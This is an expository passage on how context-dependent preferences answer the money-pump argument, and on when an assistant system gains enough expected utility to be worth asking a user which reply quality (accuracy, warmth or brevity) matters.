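Context-dependent preferences have a separate defence against the money-pump argument. Suppose a user has reply A and pays a little each time she swaps one reply for another. On her phone she wants brevity, so she swaps A for C. Later she needs to comfort a friend, so she swaps C for B. Back at her desk she wants accuracy, so she swaps B for A. She ends up with A and less money, but each time she paid for a reply she needed. Her preferences do not cycle within any one context, so no series of trades within that context could return her to the same reply with less money.

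This defence fails if the trader controls the context. A service could keep telling her that her reply is too long, then too cold, then too vague, and charge for each rewrite before she has used the previous one. The defence also fails for someone who chooses between two options by the feature on which they differ most, because the trader sets that context by choosing what to offer. Redescribing the options as "A instead of B" makes the preferences consistent, but the person still loses the money. A system can protect itself by choosing once from the whole set, or by refusing to pay to return to an option it has already given up.

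### When to ask the user

Asking the user which priority applies lets the system use the first rule, but it takes the user's time. If accuracy, warmth and brevity are equally likely priorities, each of the three replies has an average utility of 1.33. If the user names the right priority, the system can always send a reply with a utility of 3, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption reduces utility by less than 1.67.

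If the system is already 90% sure that the user wants accuracy, with 5% for each alternative, sending A is worth 2.75 on average, and asking first gains only 0.25. But if the user's answer holds for ten replies, asking gains 2.5 in total, so a question can be worth asking at the start of a long conversation even when it would not be for a single reply.

These calculations assume that the system can measure annoyance on the same scale as the quality of a reply, and that users know what they want. A user who answers "just give me the best one" has not named a priority. If a user's criterion depends on the replies, they may only be able to answer after seeing them, so showing two short drafts may work better than asking an abstract question. If the same reply is best under every likely priority, there is no reason to ask.
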